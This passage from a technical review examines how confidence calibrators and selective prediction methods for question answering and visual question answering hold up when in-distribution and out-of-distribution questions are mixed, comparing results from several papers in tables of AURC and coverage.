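| Best possible | 9.64 | 74.92 | 66.59 |

At 80% accuracy, the SQuAD-only calibrator answered 5.4 percentage points more of the questions than MaxProb did, or about 435 more in a test set of 8,000. It lowered AURC by 1.27 points, about 12% of the 10.9-point gap between MaxProb and the floor. That is a useful gain for a small classifier that a developer can train in minutes, but the system still withheld many correct answers.

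Averaging over dropout runs did better than the calibrator and needs no held-out questions. Adding a calibrator to it raised coverage by less than a point at 80% accuracy and by almost five points at 90%. This suggests that the quality of the raw signal matters at least as much as the function fitted to it. But averaging takes 30 times the computation and requires access to the inside of the model, which users of a commercial service usually don't have. It also matters how the dropout runs are used. Kamath and colleagues tried the variance of the 30 probabilities as a confidence score, on the theory that an answer is doubtful if its probability varies widely between runs, but its AURC was 28.13%, far worse than MaxProb's.

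The tests of this calibrator used only equal mixtures, so there is no curve to compare with FiD's. But its AURC could not have stayed steady. A BERT-base reader of the same kind, trained on SQuAD by another group, had an AURC of 6.71% on SQuAD questions with MaxProb alone. On the equal mixtures, even a perfect confidence score would have given a higher AURC, 9.64%.

### Comparisons across tasks

In *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) compared confidence scores on 17 datasets for three tasks, including question answering, and fitted every calibrator on ID data alone. Overall, no method beat MaxProb consistently and by a considerable margin.

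For question answering, they trained on SQuAD and tested on SQuAD, on OOD datasets, and on adversarial datasets, whose questions are designed to cause errors (they don't specify which datasets). Besides a copy of the random forest classifier, they tried two other calibrators. One is a random forest that predicts a graded target, 0.5 + MaxProb/2 for a correct answer and 0.5 − MaxProb/2 for a wrong one. The other is a second BERT model that reads the entire text and predicts whether the answer is right. The table gives AURC in percent.

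| Confidence score | SQuAD | OOD average | Adversarial average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 6.71 | 46.73 | 33.69 |
| Dropout, 30 runs | 6.00 | 44.35 | 33.05 |
| Forest, right or wrong | 6.15 | 45.93 | 33.27 |
| Forest, graded target | 6.25 | 45.94 | 33.18 |
| BERT calibrator | 14.72 | 60.31 | 47.87 |

The results for question answering are slightly better than the overall conclusion suggests. Varshney and colleagues write that all the approaches fail to match MaxProb on adversarial data, but in this table only the BERT calibrator falls short. The other methods beat MaxProb slightly in every column, and dropout is again the best.

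Each test set is also either all ID or all OOD, so the calibrator never has to compare SQuAD answers with OOD ones, which is where it should help most. The forest classifier gained 0.56 points on SQuAD and 0.80 on the OOD datasets, while a very similar forest trained by Kamath and colleagues gained 1.27 on equal mixtures. The reader models differed, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. A larger gain on mixtures is still what one would expect if part of the benefit came from comparing answers across datasets, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

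Kamath and colleagues claim that MaxProb performs well when all the questions come from one source. Their own sweep couldn't settle this, but the OOD column also helps test it. If the two groups' readers were equally accurate and the OOD average covers the same five datasets, the floor would be about 26% on the OOD datasets and a random ranking would get about 61%. MaxProb's normalised AURC would then be about 59%, compared with 28% on SQuAD. This would mean that MaxProb ranks answers to unfamiliar questions much less well than answers to familiar ones, even when the two aren't mixed. The forest classifier improves the OOD figure only to about 57%, and the BERT calibrator is close to random.

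The BERT calibrator failed even though it received the most information. Varshney and colleagues suggest that the texts of correctly and incorrectly answered questions don't differ enough for a model to learn the distinction directly, and that a few chosen inputs make the pattern easier to find.

A chosen input can also fail, as their results on language inference show. In this task, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or is neutral. On the DNLI dataset, the model was right on 94% of the pairs it labelled as following, 91% of those it labelled as contradictions and only 76% of those it labelled as neutral. The forest classifier took the predicted label as an input and used this pattern to cut the AURC on DNLI from 7.36% to 3.88%. On OOD data, it cut the AURC only from 53.59% to 52.35%. A developer with only ID data could not have known that the pattern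 would help so little on OOD data.

The same researchers proposed a richer calibrator. In the method of Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Towards Improving Selective Prediction Ability of NLP Systems*, one keeps a record of the model's progress during training. After each pass over the training data, the model processes the held-out examples, and one notes the probability p that it gives to the correct answer. The average over all E passes is

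s = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_E) / E

and the difficulty of the example is 1 − s. An example that the model gets right from the start has a low difficulty. A random forest then learns to predict the following target from inputs such as MaxProb, sentence length, and the number of words that the two sentences share:

- 0.5 + max(s, MaxProb)/2 if the model's final prediction is correct
- 0.5 − min(s, MaxProb)/2 if it is wrong

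The difficulty is needed only for fitting, so nobody has to compute it for new questions. Oddly, among wrong predictions, a harder example (lower s) gets a higher target, closer to 0.5, although the method's premise is that harder examples are less likely to be right.

Varshney and colleagues measured how much of the gap between MaxProb's AURC and the lowest possible AURC each calibrator removed. On SNLI, the language inference dataset they trained on, the new method removed 15.8% and the ordinary forest classifier 9.0%. On OOD data, they removed 2.2% and 0.4% for MNLI, a broader inference dataset, and 5.6% and 0.6% for a set of stress tests. For duplicate detection, where the model decides whether two texts mean the same, the new method removed more of the gap on the OOD dataset (13.9%) than on the in-distribution one (6.2%). None of these results concern question answering. They suggest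 that a better training target can help with transfer, but the gains on OOD inference data are small, so there is little reason to expect much more from a question-answering model.

### A sweep in visual question answering

The most complete test comes from visual question answering (VQA), a related task in which the system gets an image instead of a passage. In *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023) trained several models on VQA v2, a large standard dataset, and used AdVQA for the out-of-distribution questions. AdVQA's images come from the same source as VQA v2's, but annotators wrote its questions specifically to make VQA models fail.

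Dancette and colleagues built test sets with 10%, 33%, 50% and 67% AdVQA questions. They trained a calibrator, the Selector, on about 86,000 held-out VQA v2 questions. It is a small neural network that predicts how accurate an answer is from the answer's probability and the model's internal representations of the image, question and answer. Unlike Kamath and colleagues, they trained the calibrator once and then varied only the test mixture, as would happen in real use.

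The table gives the results, in percent, for OFA-Base, a model with 180 million parameters. The author calculated the floors from the accuracies. The floors are slight underestimates because VQA scoring gives partial credit for answers that only some annotators gave.

| OOD share | Accuracy | AURC floor | AURC, MaxProb | AURC, Selector | Coverage at 5% risk, MaxProb | Coverage at 5% risk, Selector |
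|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.9 | 3.5 | 7.99 | 7.32 | 45.60 | 49.16 |
| 10 | 71.6 | 4.5 | 10.10 | 9.19 | 36.07 | 41.48 |
| 33 | 64.2 | 7.4 | 15.71 | 14.44 | 18.83 | 25.19 |
| 50 | 59.2 | 9.8 | 20.80 | 19.00 | 5.78 | 15.98 |
| 67 | 53.7 | 12.9 | 26.47 | 24.45 | 0.45 | 8.23 |

The AURC of the ID-trained Selector rose substantially as the share of OOD data increased. A second set of results for the same model and type of Selector shows almost the same change. AURC rose from 9.34% at 10% OOD to 18.97% at 50%, and coverage at 5% risk fell from 41.64% to 15.98%.

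Much of this increase was unavoidable. At an OOD share of 50%, the floor is 9.8%, higher than the 7.32% that the Selector achieved with no OOD questions. But the Selector's ranking also got worse. Its normalised AURC rose from 18% with no OOD questions to 35% at the highest OOD share. If it had stayed at 18%, the AURC at that share would have been about 18.8%. Lower accuracy therefore accounts for roughly 11.5 points of the 17.1-point rise, and poorer ranking for the other 5.6.

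The Selector nevertheless kept its advantage over MaxProb, removing 15% to 16% of the gap between MaxProb and the floor at all five OOD shares. For the two other models in the study, the figures range from about 12% to 20%. The gap grew fast as the questions became less familiar, but calibration on ID data kept removing roughly the same fraction of it.

The absolute gain was most visible for users who tolerate few errors. When half the questions came from AdVQA, MaxProb could answer only 6% of questions at 5% risk, and the Selector only 16%.

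Dancette and colleagues also gave the Selector a direct measure of unfamiliarity that requires only ID data. One version was the distance between a new question's representation and its nearest neighbours in the training set. At an OOD share of 10%, adding this distance changed the AURC from 9.29% to 9.27%. AdVQA is hard for such a measure because its images look just like the training images.

### Learning from Your Peers

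The main model can't train on questions held out for a calibrator, but using the same questions for both doesn't work well if the model has partly memorised them. CLIP-ViL, one of the models that Dancette and colleagues tested, got 87.4% of its training questions right but only about 71% of new ones. A Selector trained on its answers to the training questions therefore gets too few examples of errors. When CLIP-ViL and its Selector were trained on the same data, the system could answer only 6.45% of ID questions at 1% risk, compared with 15.79% when the Selector was trained on held-out questions.

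Learning from Your Peers, their solution, works as follows:

1. Divide all the training data into N parts (they used ten) so that no image appears in more than one part.
2. Train N separate models, the peers, each on all the parts except one.
3. Have each peer answer the questions in the part it didn't see, and mark its answers.
4. Train the final model on all the data.
5. Train the Selector on top of the final model, again on all the data, with the peers' marks as its targets.

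The Selector thus learns which questions a model of this kind tends to get wrong when they weren't in its training data. Answering a question uses only the final model and the Selector, so it takes no more computation than before. Training takes several times as much, although two peer models worked almost as well as ten.

The method raised CLIP-ViL's in-distribution coverage at 1% risk to 18.40%. The table compares the method with a held-out Selector for OFA-Large, the largest and most accurate of the models. All figures are percentages.

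| OOD share | AURC, held-out Selector | AURC, peers | Coverage at 1% risk, held-out Selector | Coverage at 1% risk, peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.81 | 5.60 | 30.86 | 32.92 |
| 10 | 7.33 | 7.17 | 23.53 | 25.38 |
| 33 | 11.60 | 11.75 | 9.18 | 9.44 |
| 50 | 15.52 | 15.78 | 5.56 | 3.51 |
| 67 | 20.44 | 20.94 | 3.03 | 0.08 |

The paper's abstract emphasises the result at an OOD share of 10%, where MaxProb answers less than 5% of questions at 1% risk and the new method answers 25.38%. Nearly all of that difference comes from having a Selector, since the held-out version already reaches 23.53%. The peers add about two percentage points, but they make the AURC slightly worse when the OOD share is 33% or higher.

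Dancette and colleagues suggest that the largest model may overfit the additional training data without gaining enough from it. In a compromise they tried, the final model doesn't train on the held-out questions, and the Selector uses that model's own scores on them. Its AURC at the highest OOD share was 20.63%, between those of the other two methods. For the smaller OFA-Base, Learning from Your Peers had a lower AURC than the held-out Selector at every share. Learning from Your Peers is a good way to use ID data more fully, but its effect under a large shift depends on the model.

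A few confident errors can drastically change coverage at 1% risk, so this measure should be read with some caution. OFA-Base with MaxProb covered 3.45% of ID questions at this risk when trained on the smaller dataset and 14.88% when trained on the larger one, while its AURC fell only from 7.99% to 7.79%.

### Later tests

No later study seems to have repeated the sweep from Natural Questions to TriviaQA. One later study, *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues, 2025), reused the mixtures of VQA v2 and AdVQA. It changed how the model learns instead of adding a calibrator. Variational training produces a probability distribution for each network weight rather than a single value. To answer a question, the method draws 64 sets of weights and runs the network with each. The confidence score is the average probability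 of the chosen answer minus its standard deviation across the runs, so an answer on which the runs disagree ranks lower.

As the share of AdVQA questions grew, accuracy fell equally fast with variational and conventional training, but the variational models stayed better calibrated. This agrees with the dropout results for text, where repeated runs of a slightly altered network also gave a better score without OOD data. Wieczorek and colleagues also found that temperature scaling and a related method consistently improved selective prediction slightly with either kind of training.

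More recent work tends to test on datasets that are entirely OOD. *SIEVES* (2026), for example, uses five such benchmarks for visual questions, on the grounds that the traditional ones tend to be in-distribution for recent models. For language models, *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) moved confidence methods from TriviaQA or *Jeopardy!* questions to the biomedical questions of BioASQ, and the advantage of what it calls oracle training disappeared. Such tests show whether a confidence score still works on new material, but not what happens when one threshold is applied to a mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions.

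### Why the results differ

The table compares the experiments on a common scale, normalised AURC, before and after calibration on in-distribution data alone. It also gives the error rate, which limits what any confidence score can achieve. The calibration method is temperature prediction for extractive question answering, and the forecaster, the SQuAD-only forest or the held-out Selector for the other experiments. All figures are approximate percentages.

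| Test set | Error rate | AURC floor | Normalised AURC before | Normalised AURC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, generative | 59 | 22.3 | 86 | 46 |
| Natural Questions, extractive | 64 | 26.7 | 56 | 43 |
| Half SQuAD, half another dataset | 40 | 9.6 | 36 | 32 |
| VQA v2 | 25 | 3.5 | 21 | 18 |
| Half VQA v2, half AdVQA | 41 | 9.8 | 35 | 30 |
| Half VQA v2, half VizWiz | 52 | 16.7 | 25 | 17 |

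The generative system gained by far the most from calibration, but it also started with by far the worst score. Even after calibration, and with no OOD questions in the test set, it ranked its answers less well than the uncalibrated SQuAD reader did on a test set that was half OOD. A large gain from calibration may therefore reflect a poor original score more than the quality of the calibrator. A developer whose model already has a reasonable MaxProb should expect results closer to those for SQuAD and VQA, which are similar even though one concerns text and the other images.

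Accuracy on the original dataset explains much of the difference between the curves. The generative system was wrong on 59% of familiar questions, so adding questions from a dataset of similar difficulty had little effect on its error rate. The SQuAD reader was wrong on 19% of familiar questions and about 61% of the others, and no confidence score can offset an increase that large. A flat curve is easier to achieve when a system does poorly from the start. The generative system's AURC of 39% was twice the SQuAD reader's when half the reader's questions were OOD.

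The kind of shift also matters, as the last two rows show most clearly. VizWiz consists of photographs that people with visual impairments took with their phones and the questions they asked about them. OFA-Base answered only about a fifth of these questions correctly, compared with a little over two-fifths of the AdVQA questions, so its error rate was higher on the VizWiz mixture. But the Selector's normalised AURC was 17% on the VizWiz mixture, as good as on VQA v2 alone, and 30% on the AdVQA mixture.

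Dancette and colleagues point out that VizWiz is much easier than AdVQA to tell apart from the training data. Its answers can therefore be ranked near the bottom, which is mostly right because so many of them are wrong. AdVQA's questions look ordinary but are harder, so an answer to one of them is more likely to be wrong than an answer to a VQA v2 question with the same internal signals. This breaks the condition for a calibrator to transfer. That condition may have roughly held for TriviaQA with a reader trained on Natural Questions, but checking would require at least the system's accuracy at each OOD share.

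## What examples from a third dataset add

A developer can't collect the unfamiliar questions that future users will ask, but can usually get labelled questions from a dataset other than the training one. Kamath and colleagues call these questions known OOD data and used them to give the calibrator examples of how the reader behaves outside SQuAD.

They ran the SQuAD reader on 2,000 held-out SQuAD questions and 2,000 questions from an OOD dataset, such as NewsQA, and graded its answers. They trained the random forest on 1,600 answers from each dataset and used the other 400 to choose its settings. They then tested the forest on an equal mixture of SQuAD and a third dataset, such as TriviaQA, which they had not used to train or tune it. The five OOD datasets give 20 such pairs, and the results are averages over all 20.

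This calibrator had an AURC of 18.47% and answered 56.06% of the questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 20.54% and 48.23% for MaxProb. The SQuAD-only calibrator achieved 61% of the improvement in AURC and 69% of the improvement in coverage. When the calibrators also used dropout inputs, adding the third dataset lowered the AURC only from 17.84% to 17.31%.

In *Know When To Abstain*, a Stanford student project that Jia mentored, Xie and Wang ran a similar experiment with the same kind of reader and the same six datasets, but found a very different split. A calibrator trained only on SQuAD lowered AURC from MaxProb's 20.25% to 20.08%, while one trained on both SQuAD and known OOD data lowered it to 18.23%. SQuAD data alone achieved only 8% of the improvement. A calibrator trained only on known OOD data did worse than MaxProb, at 20.84%, so it was the contrast between the two datasets that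 helped.

The calibrator's inputs probably explain the difference. Xie and Wang left out passage length, which Kamath and colleagues had found very useful. They used question length instead, and added 12 numbers that describe how strongly BERT's first layer connects the question's words to the passage. Without them, the AURC rose to 19.68%. How much a developer can achieve with ID data alone thus depends on whether the inputs mean the same thing in other datasets.

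Xie and Wang also tested on SQuAD and on the OOD datasets separately. The calibrator with known OOD data barely changed the AURC on SQuAD (from 6.58% to 6.41%) or on OOD questions (from 44.13% to 44.18%), so its benefit came entirely from comparing answers across datasets. On OOD questions alone, MaxProb's AURC was about halfway from the floor to that of a random ranking, compared with 28% of the way on SQuAD. This supports the earlier estimate that MaxProb ranks answers to unfamiliar questions less well, and examples from a third dataset didn't fix that weakness.

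### Which datasets help each other

In Kamath and colleagues' experiments, the calibrator beat MaxProb for all 20 pairs of OOD datasets, and by more when the two datasets were similar. Examples from TriviaQA helped on SearchQA and vice versa; both datasets use text from the web. Examples from NewsQA, the only other dataset without Wikipedia passages, helped on both. No dataset's examples helped much on HotpotQA, and Kamath and colleagues attribute this to its multi-step questions.

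The table shows the pairs in Xie and Wang's experiment. Each figure, calculated from their results, is the percentage by which the calibrator reduced the gap between MaxProb's AURC and the floor. Figures in brackets are for calibrators trained on examples from the test dataset.

| Known OOD data | HotpotQA | NewsQA | SearchQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | (29) | 13 | 20 | 26 | 7 |
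| NewsQA | 25 | (23) | 20 | 28 | 10 |
| SearchQA | 23 | 15 | (27) | 29 | 14 |
| TriviaQA | 25 | 20 | 26 | (33) | 14 |
| Natural Questions | 6 | 10 | 23 | 19 | (17) |

TriviaQA and SearchQA again pair well, but here three of the other datasets helped a great deal with HotpotQA, which casts doubt on the explanation based on its multi-step questions. The results may differ because the calibrators had different inputs or because Kamath and colleagues used only the hard HotpotQA questions.

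Natural Questions was the least useful source of known OOD data on average. It is also the most similar to SQuAD, with Wikipedia passages of about the same length, so a calibrator can learn little from it about unfamiliar questions. This suggests choosing data that differ clearly from the training set. Matching the future questions exactly seems less important, since examples from the test dataset were often only a few points better than the best alternative.

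Transfer between datasets is also uneven for newer models. *No Answer Needed* (2025) describes simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to predict whether its answer will be right. Those trained on small datasets about cities or notable people only sometimes worked on other datasets. The patterns they learned were mostly unrelated to one another, which suggests that some patterns reflected the dataset more than correctness.

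The number of examples seems to matter less than their source. For language-model confidence, *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) reports that 1,000 graded answers were almost as useful as 20,000.

### Why detecting unfamiliar questions is the wrong target

The outlier detector that Kamath and colleagues trained to recognise SQuAD questions did worse than MaxProb. This suggests that detecting OOD questions and abstaining on them is not enough, even if the main problem is comparing answers across datasets. At 90% accuracy, the detector covered 14.26% of questions, about half as many as their calibrator. The two had the same inputs, training questions and type of model, so the different labels must explain the detector's poor results.

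Even a perfect detector would rank the 39% of OOD answers that are correct below the 19% of SQuAD answers that are wrong.

Knowing the dataset still helps when combined with other information. Xie and Wang gave their system the true dataset of each test question. Setting the confidence of every OOD answer to zero and keeping MaxProb for SQuAD gave an AURC of 17.41%, better than their calibrator's 18.23%. This result seems too good, because if all OOD answers were tied, coverage at 80% accuracy should be about 52%, but they report 58.31%. The OOD answers were probably still ranked by MaxProb. Adding the true dataset to the calibrator's inputs lowered the AURC further, to 16.71%. A deployed system would have to predict the dataset, and its predictions would be least reliable for OOD questions that resemble its training questions.

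### Retraining the reader on the same examples

A developer could add the 2,000 extra examples to the reader's training data and continue to use MaxProb, instead of fitting a calibrator. Kamath and colleagues found that this gave 51.75% coverage at 80% accuracy, 4.3 points less than the calibrator. Fitting a calibrator worked better at every amount of known OOD data they tried. Xie and Wang also found that the calibrator did better, with an AURC of 18.23% compared with 19.85% for retraining.

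The order reverses when the extra examples come from the test dataset itself. The table compares the two cases, in percent, for Kamath and colleagues' readers. The floor and normalised AURC for the retrained readers follow from their accuracies.

| Extra examples from | Use | AURC | AURC floor | Normalised AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | MaxProb | 20.54 | 9.6 | 36 |
| Third dataset | Calibrator | 18.47 | 9.6 | 29 |
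| Third dataset | Retraining | 19.61 | 8.8 | 36 |
| Test dataset | Calibrator | 17.87 | 9.6 | 27 |
| Test dataset | Retraining | 16.35 | 6.2 | 38 |

Retraining on examples from the test dataset didn't improve the ranking any more than retraining on a third dataset had. It lowered the AURC by 4.2 points, of which 3.4 came from the lower floor, because the reader got more questions right.

The advantage of calibrating also depends on the confidence score. When both methods used 30 dropout runs, the retrained reader answered 59.60% of questions at 80% accuracy and the calibrator answered 59.99%. At 90% accuracy, the calibrator still answered clearly more questions, 34.99% against 30.40%.

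### Giving the calibrator the question and passage

Seven numbers contain little information about what a question is about. In *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) added a vector representing the whole question and passage to the inputs. They computed it by averaging, over all tokens, the 768-number vectors from the reader's last layer. They also translated the passage or the question into French or German and back, ran the reader on the paraphrase, and added the resulting average vector to the inputs.

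Gradient-boosted trees were trained on answers from SQuAD and one other dataset, then tested on the four remaining datasets. The table shows the percent coverage at 80% accuracy on these out-of-distribution datasets.

| Calibrator inputs | Trained on SQuAD and HotpotQA | Trained on SQuAD and Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb alone | 38.3 | 45.9 |
| Probabilities, lengths and dropout | 39.7 | 51.5 |
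| Average vector | 41.6 | 54.3 |
| All of these | 42.7 | 56.5 |
| All, with paraphrased question | 42.5 | 55.9 |
| All, with paraphrased passage | 43.9 | 57.6 |

The average vector and the older inputs complemented each other, and paraphrasing the passage added about a point. The coverage figures aren't comparable with those of Kamath and colleagues. To reach 57.6% coverage at 80% accuracy, the reader must answer at least 46% of all the questions correctly, but Kamath and colleagues' reader averaged 38% on the same four datasets, so the test questions or the reader must have differed.

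The calibrator did fairly well without any information from the reader. With a vector from an ordinary BERT model, it correctly classified 62.3% of the OOD answers as right or wrong, compared with 61.2% when it used the probabilities, lengths and dropout inputs. Part of this accuracy may come from recognising which dataset a question belongs to. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the vectors for SQuAD and HotpotQA, a straight line almost separated the two datasets, but correct and incorrect answers were much harder to separate.

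The richer inputs helped less against questions designed to fool the model. In one version of SQuAD, each passage ends with an added sentence that resembles the question but gives a false answer. With the richer inputs, coverage rose from 25.4% to 37.3% for a calibrator trained on such examples, but only from 24.7% to 27.5% for one trained on six ordinary datasets.

### Where a third dataset did not help

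Dancette and colleagues tried known OOD data for visual questions by adding VizWiz and OK-VQA to the Selector's 86,000 training examples. OK-VQA has images like those of VQA v2, but its questions require outside knowledge. They tested on mixtures of VQA v2 and the adversarial AdVQA questions. The AURC rose from 9.34% to 9.36% on the mixture with 10% AdVQA questions and from 18.97% to 19.08% on the one with 50%. They describe this as a decrease in performance, but the differences are tiny and come from single runs, so "no effect" seems fairer.

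The most convincing explanation is the kind of distribution shift. VizWiz examples can train the Selector to give lower confidence to answers about unusual photographs, but this doesn't help with AdVQA, whose images look ordinary. The text datasets differ in ways that are easy to measure, such as passage length. Kamath and colleagues' calibrator did worse with known OOD data but without passage length as an input than it did with passage length and only SQuAD data. Zhang and colleagues' weak results on adversarial questions also fit this explanation.

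The Selector may also have had less to gain because it already received detailed information about the image, question and answer, and had 27 times as many ID examples as the SQuAD-only calibrator. Better inputs reduced the benefit of the third dataset in the dropout experiment on text. But the Selector's AURC on the equal mixture was still about nine points above the floor, so it had plenty of room to improve.

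Dancette and colleagues suggest that methods for handling OOD examples may work less well on images and text together. Their experiment can't show this, because it both changed the task and used an adversarial test set. Using known OOD data for a more ordinary shift in visual questions would separate the effects of these two changes.

### A few labelled examples from the new dataset

Sometimes a developer can label a few hundred of the new questions but can't retrain the model, for instance because a company offers it only as an online service. Ye and Durrett (2021) studied this case in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, using a SQuAD reader built on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT.

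One calibrator uses estimates of how much each word influenced the question-answering model's prediction. A method called LIME produces these estimates by hiding different sets of words, recording how the prediction changes, and fitting a linear formula that gives each word a weight. The calibrator receives the total weight for each kind of word, such as proper nouns in the question. An answer is more likely to be wrong if the names in the question had little influence on it.

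The table shows the area under the curve of F1 against coverage, where higher is better. All test questions come from the new dataset.

| Method | Labelled examples | Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 0 | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Kamath-style inputs | 100 | 72.7 | 74.8 | 75.2 |
| Kamath-style inputs | 500 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| With word weights | 100 | 78.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
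| With word weights | 500 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Retrained reader | 500 | 92.7 | 77.6 | 82.5 |

On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, 100 examples were too few for the simpler calibrator to match MaxProb. The word weights helped on all three datasets, but they require running the reader many times for each question. Retraining, where possible, was clearly better on two of the three datasets, which agrees with Kamath and colleagues' result.

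Ye and Durrett also repeated the test with known OOD data on mixtures with SQuAD. When they trained on HotpotQA and tested on adversarial SQuAD questions, MaxProb scored 85.0, the simpler calibrator 86.1 and the calibrator with word weights 91.7. A calibrator can therefore handle adversarial questions without having seen any before, if its inputs show what the reader relied on. They did not train a version on SQuAD alone, so it is unclear how much the HotpotQA examples contributed.

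### Unlabelled and generated questions

A running service quickly collects real questions, but labelling them takes time. Importance weighting uses them without labels. One trains a classifier to tell the new questions from the original ones, then gives each labelled original question x the weight

r(x) = d(x) / (1 − d(x))

where d(x) is the classifier's probability that x is a new question, given equal numbers of both. The calibrator is then fitted as usual, except that questions resembling the new ones count more. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) applies this to Platt and temperature scaling.

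Importance weighting assumes that the model is equally likely to answer a given question correctly whichever dataset it comes from, and that the original data contain enough questions like the new ones. SQuAD has hardly any passages as long as TriviaQA's, so no weights could make up for the shortage. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) adds that the calibration still uses the original data, where the model is usually more accurate.

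Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy*, instead estimate the model's accuracy on the new data and adjust its confidence to match. They report much better calibration than with importance weighting, but their results are not for question answering. Matching confidence to overall accuracy also doesn't necessarily improve the ranking of answers.

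Other methods learn from several labelled datasets how to adjust to a new one. *Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to predict a temperature from each question, then averages the predictions over the new dataset. If that dataset mixed familiar and unfamiliar questions, both would get the same temperature.

Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, trained a model to read 20 unlabelled questions and predict how accurate the answers above each confidence threshold would be. The training data were 20,000 artificial mixtures of labelled questions from different subjects. For a large Google model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, the predicted threshold achieved 90% accuracy in 85% of new mixtures, compared with 64% for a single overall threshold. The predicted threshold kept fewer of the correct answers (80%) than the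 single threshold did (88%). The new mixtures used the same subjects as the training mixtures, so this is an easier test than an unfamiliar dataset.

A developer with no new questions could generate some. Xu, Ren and Jia (2022), in *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, had a language model invent categories that a text classifier didn't know and write examples of them. They trained the classifier to be less confident on these examples, which improved its accuracy averaged over all coverages by 2.3%. In that task, every answer about an unknown category is wrong. A question-answering system can get some new questions right, so its answers to the generated questions would need to be marked right or wrong. Lowering its confidence on all of them would also penalize correct answers, as the outlier detector did.

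Recent results still favour labelled examples from the new dataset. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) compares ways of choosing a threshold for multiple-choice science questions. Combining new examples with the original ones worked better than using the original ones alone, but no better than using the same number of new examples alone. In a transfer from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, the system answered no questions, however the threshold was chosen. The paper attributes this to differences between the two datasets, but the threshold chosen only from TriviaQA examples failed too, so the confidence score or the required error rate must also have been a problem.

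## Keeping a threshold valid when the mixture changes

A deployed system uses a single threshold, whereas the AURC averages over all of them. The developer chooses that threshold on labelled questions to meet an error target, but users may ask a different mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions. The system can then miss its target, even if the confidence score ranks answers equally well on every mixture.

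### Accuracy at a fixed threshold

Let c_ID and c_OOD be the fractions of ID and OOD questions whose confidence reaches the threshold, and let s_ID and s_OOD be the accuracies of those answers. When the OOD share is w, the accuracy of all the answers given is

s(w) = [(1 − w) c_ID s_ID + w c_OOD s_OOD] / [(1 − w) c_ID + w c_OOD]

This is a weighted mean of the two accuracies. It moves from s_ID at w = 0 to s_OOD at w = 1, and it is constant only if the two are equal.

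Kamath and colleagues report the accuracy on each part of their equal mixtures at the thresholds where 80% of all answers were correct. The table combines these accuracies with the coverages calculated earlier. The calibrator is the one trained on SQuAD and a third dataset. All figures are percentages.

| Confidence score | SQuAD questions answered | Accuracy on these | OOD questions answered | Accuracy on these |
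|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 59 | 92.45 | 37 | 58.00 |
| Calibrator | 76 | 89.09 | 36 | 59.55 |

Putting these numbers into the formula shows what would happen if the developer kept each threshold while w changed.

| OOD share w | Accuracy, MaxProb | Accuracy, calibrator | Coverage, MaxProb | Coverage, calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 89 | 59 | 76 |
| 0.2 | 88 | 86 | 55 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 79 | 80 | 48 | 56 |
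| 0.8 | 68 | 70 | 42 | 44 |
| 1 | 58 | 60 | 37 | 36 |

These figures are illustrative. Their inputs are averages over several OOD datasets, which is why MaxProb comes out at 79% rather than 80% on the equal mixture. A single dataset such as SearchQA would give a much steeper fall. The calibrator's advantage is that it answers more questions. It hardly makes the threshold safer to reuse, because its accuracy still drops by 30 points across the range, compared with 34 for MaxProb.

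A stricter threshold narrows the accuracy gap between SQuAD and OOD questions but does not close it. At the thresholds for 90% overall accuracy, MaxProb was right on 97.4% of the SQuAD questions it answered and 71.2% of the OOD ones, while the calibrator was right on 94.4% and 72.3%. If 80% of the questions were OOD, the same thresholds would give an overall accuracy of about 80% for MaxProb and 83% for the calibrator.

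The developer in this example chose the threshold using the right mixture. A developer with only SQuAD questions and a target of 80% would see no reason to abstain, because the reader already gets 80.95% of them right. The system would then answer every question, and its accuracy would be about 60% on an equal mixture and 39% on OOD questions alone.

Good calibration on both datasets would keep the threshold valid when the mixture changes. If confidence matched accuracy on each dataset, answers with a confidence of 0.8 or more would be at least 80% correct on both, and therefore on every mixture. Their accuracy could still vary with w, but it wouldn't fall below 80%. This is one practical reason to care about the values of confidence scores as well as their order.

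### Effective reliability

Applying an old threshold to new data changes both coverage and risk. This makes two systems hard to compare, because one may answer more questions while the other makes fewer errors. Dancette and colleagues therefore also report effective reliability, Φ_c, a single score that averages points over all questions. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points.

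If p is the probability that an answer is right, giving it is worthwhile when p > c(1 − p), or

p > c / (1 + c)

So the system should answer when it is more than 50% sure for c = 1, about 91% sure for c = 10, and 99% sure for c = 100. (Answers that earn partial credit in visual question answering incur no penalty.)

Dancette and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest Φ_c on validation questions from VQA v2, the ID dataset, and used the same threshold on mixtures of VQA v2 and AdVQA. The table gives the results for OFA-Base, multiplied by 100. The Selector is their calibrator, trained on held-out ID questions.

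| OOD share | Φ_10, MaxProb | Φ_10, Selector | Φ_100, MaxProb | Φ_100, Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.6 | 34.4 | 6.8 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 23.2 | 27.2 | −0.3 | 9.1 |
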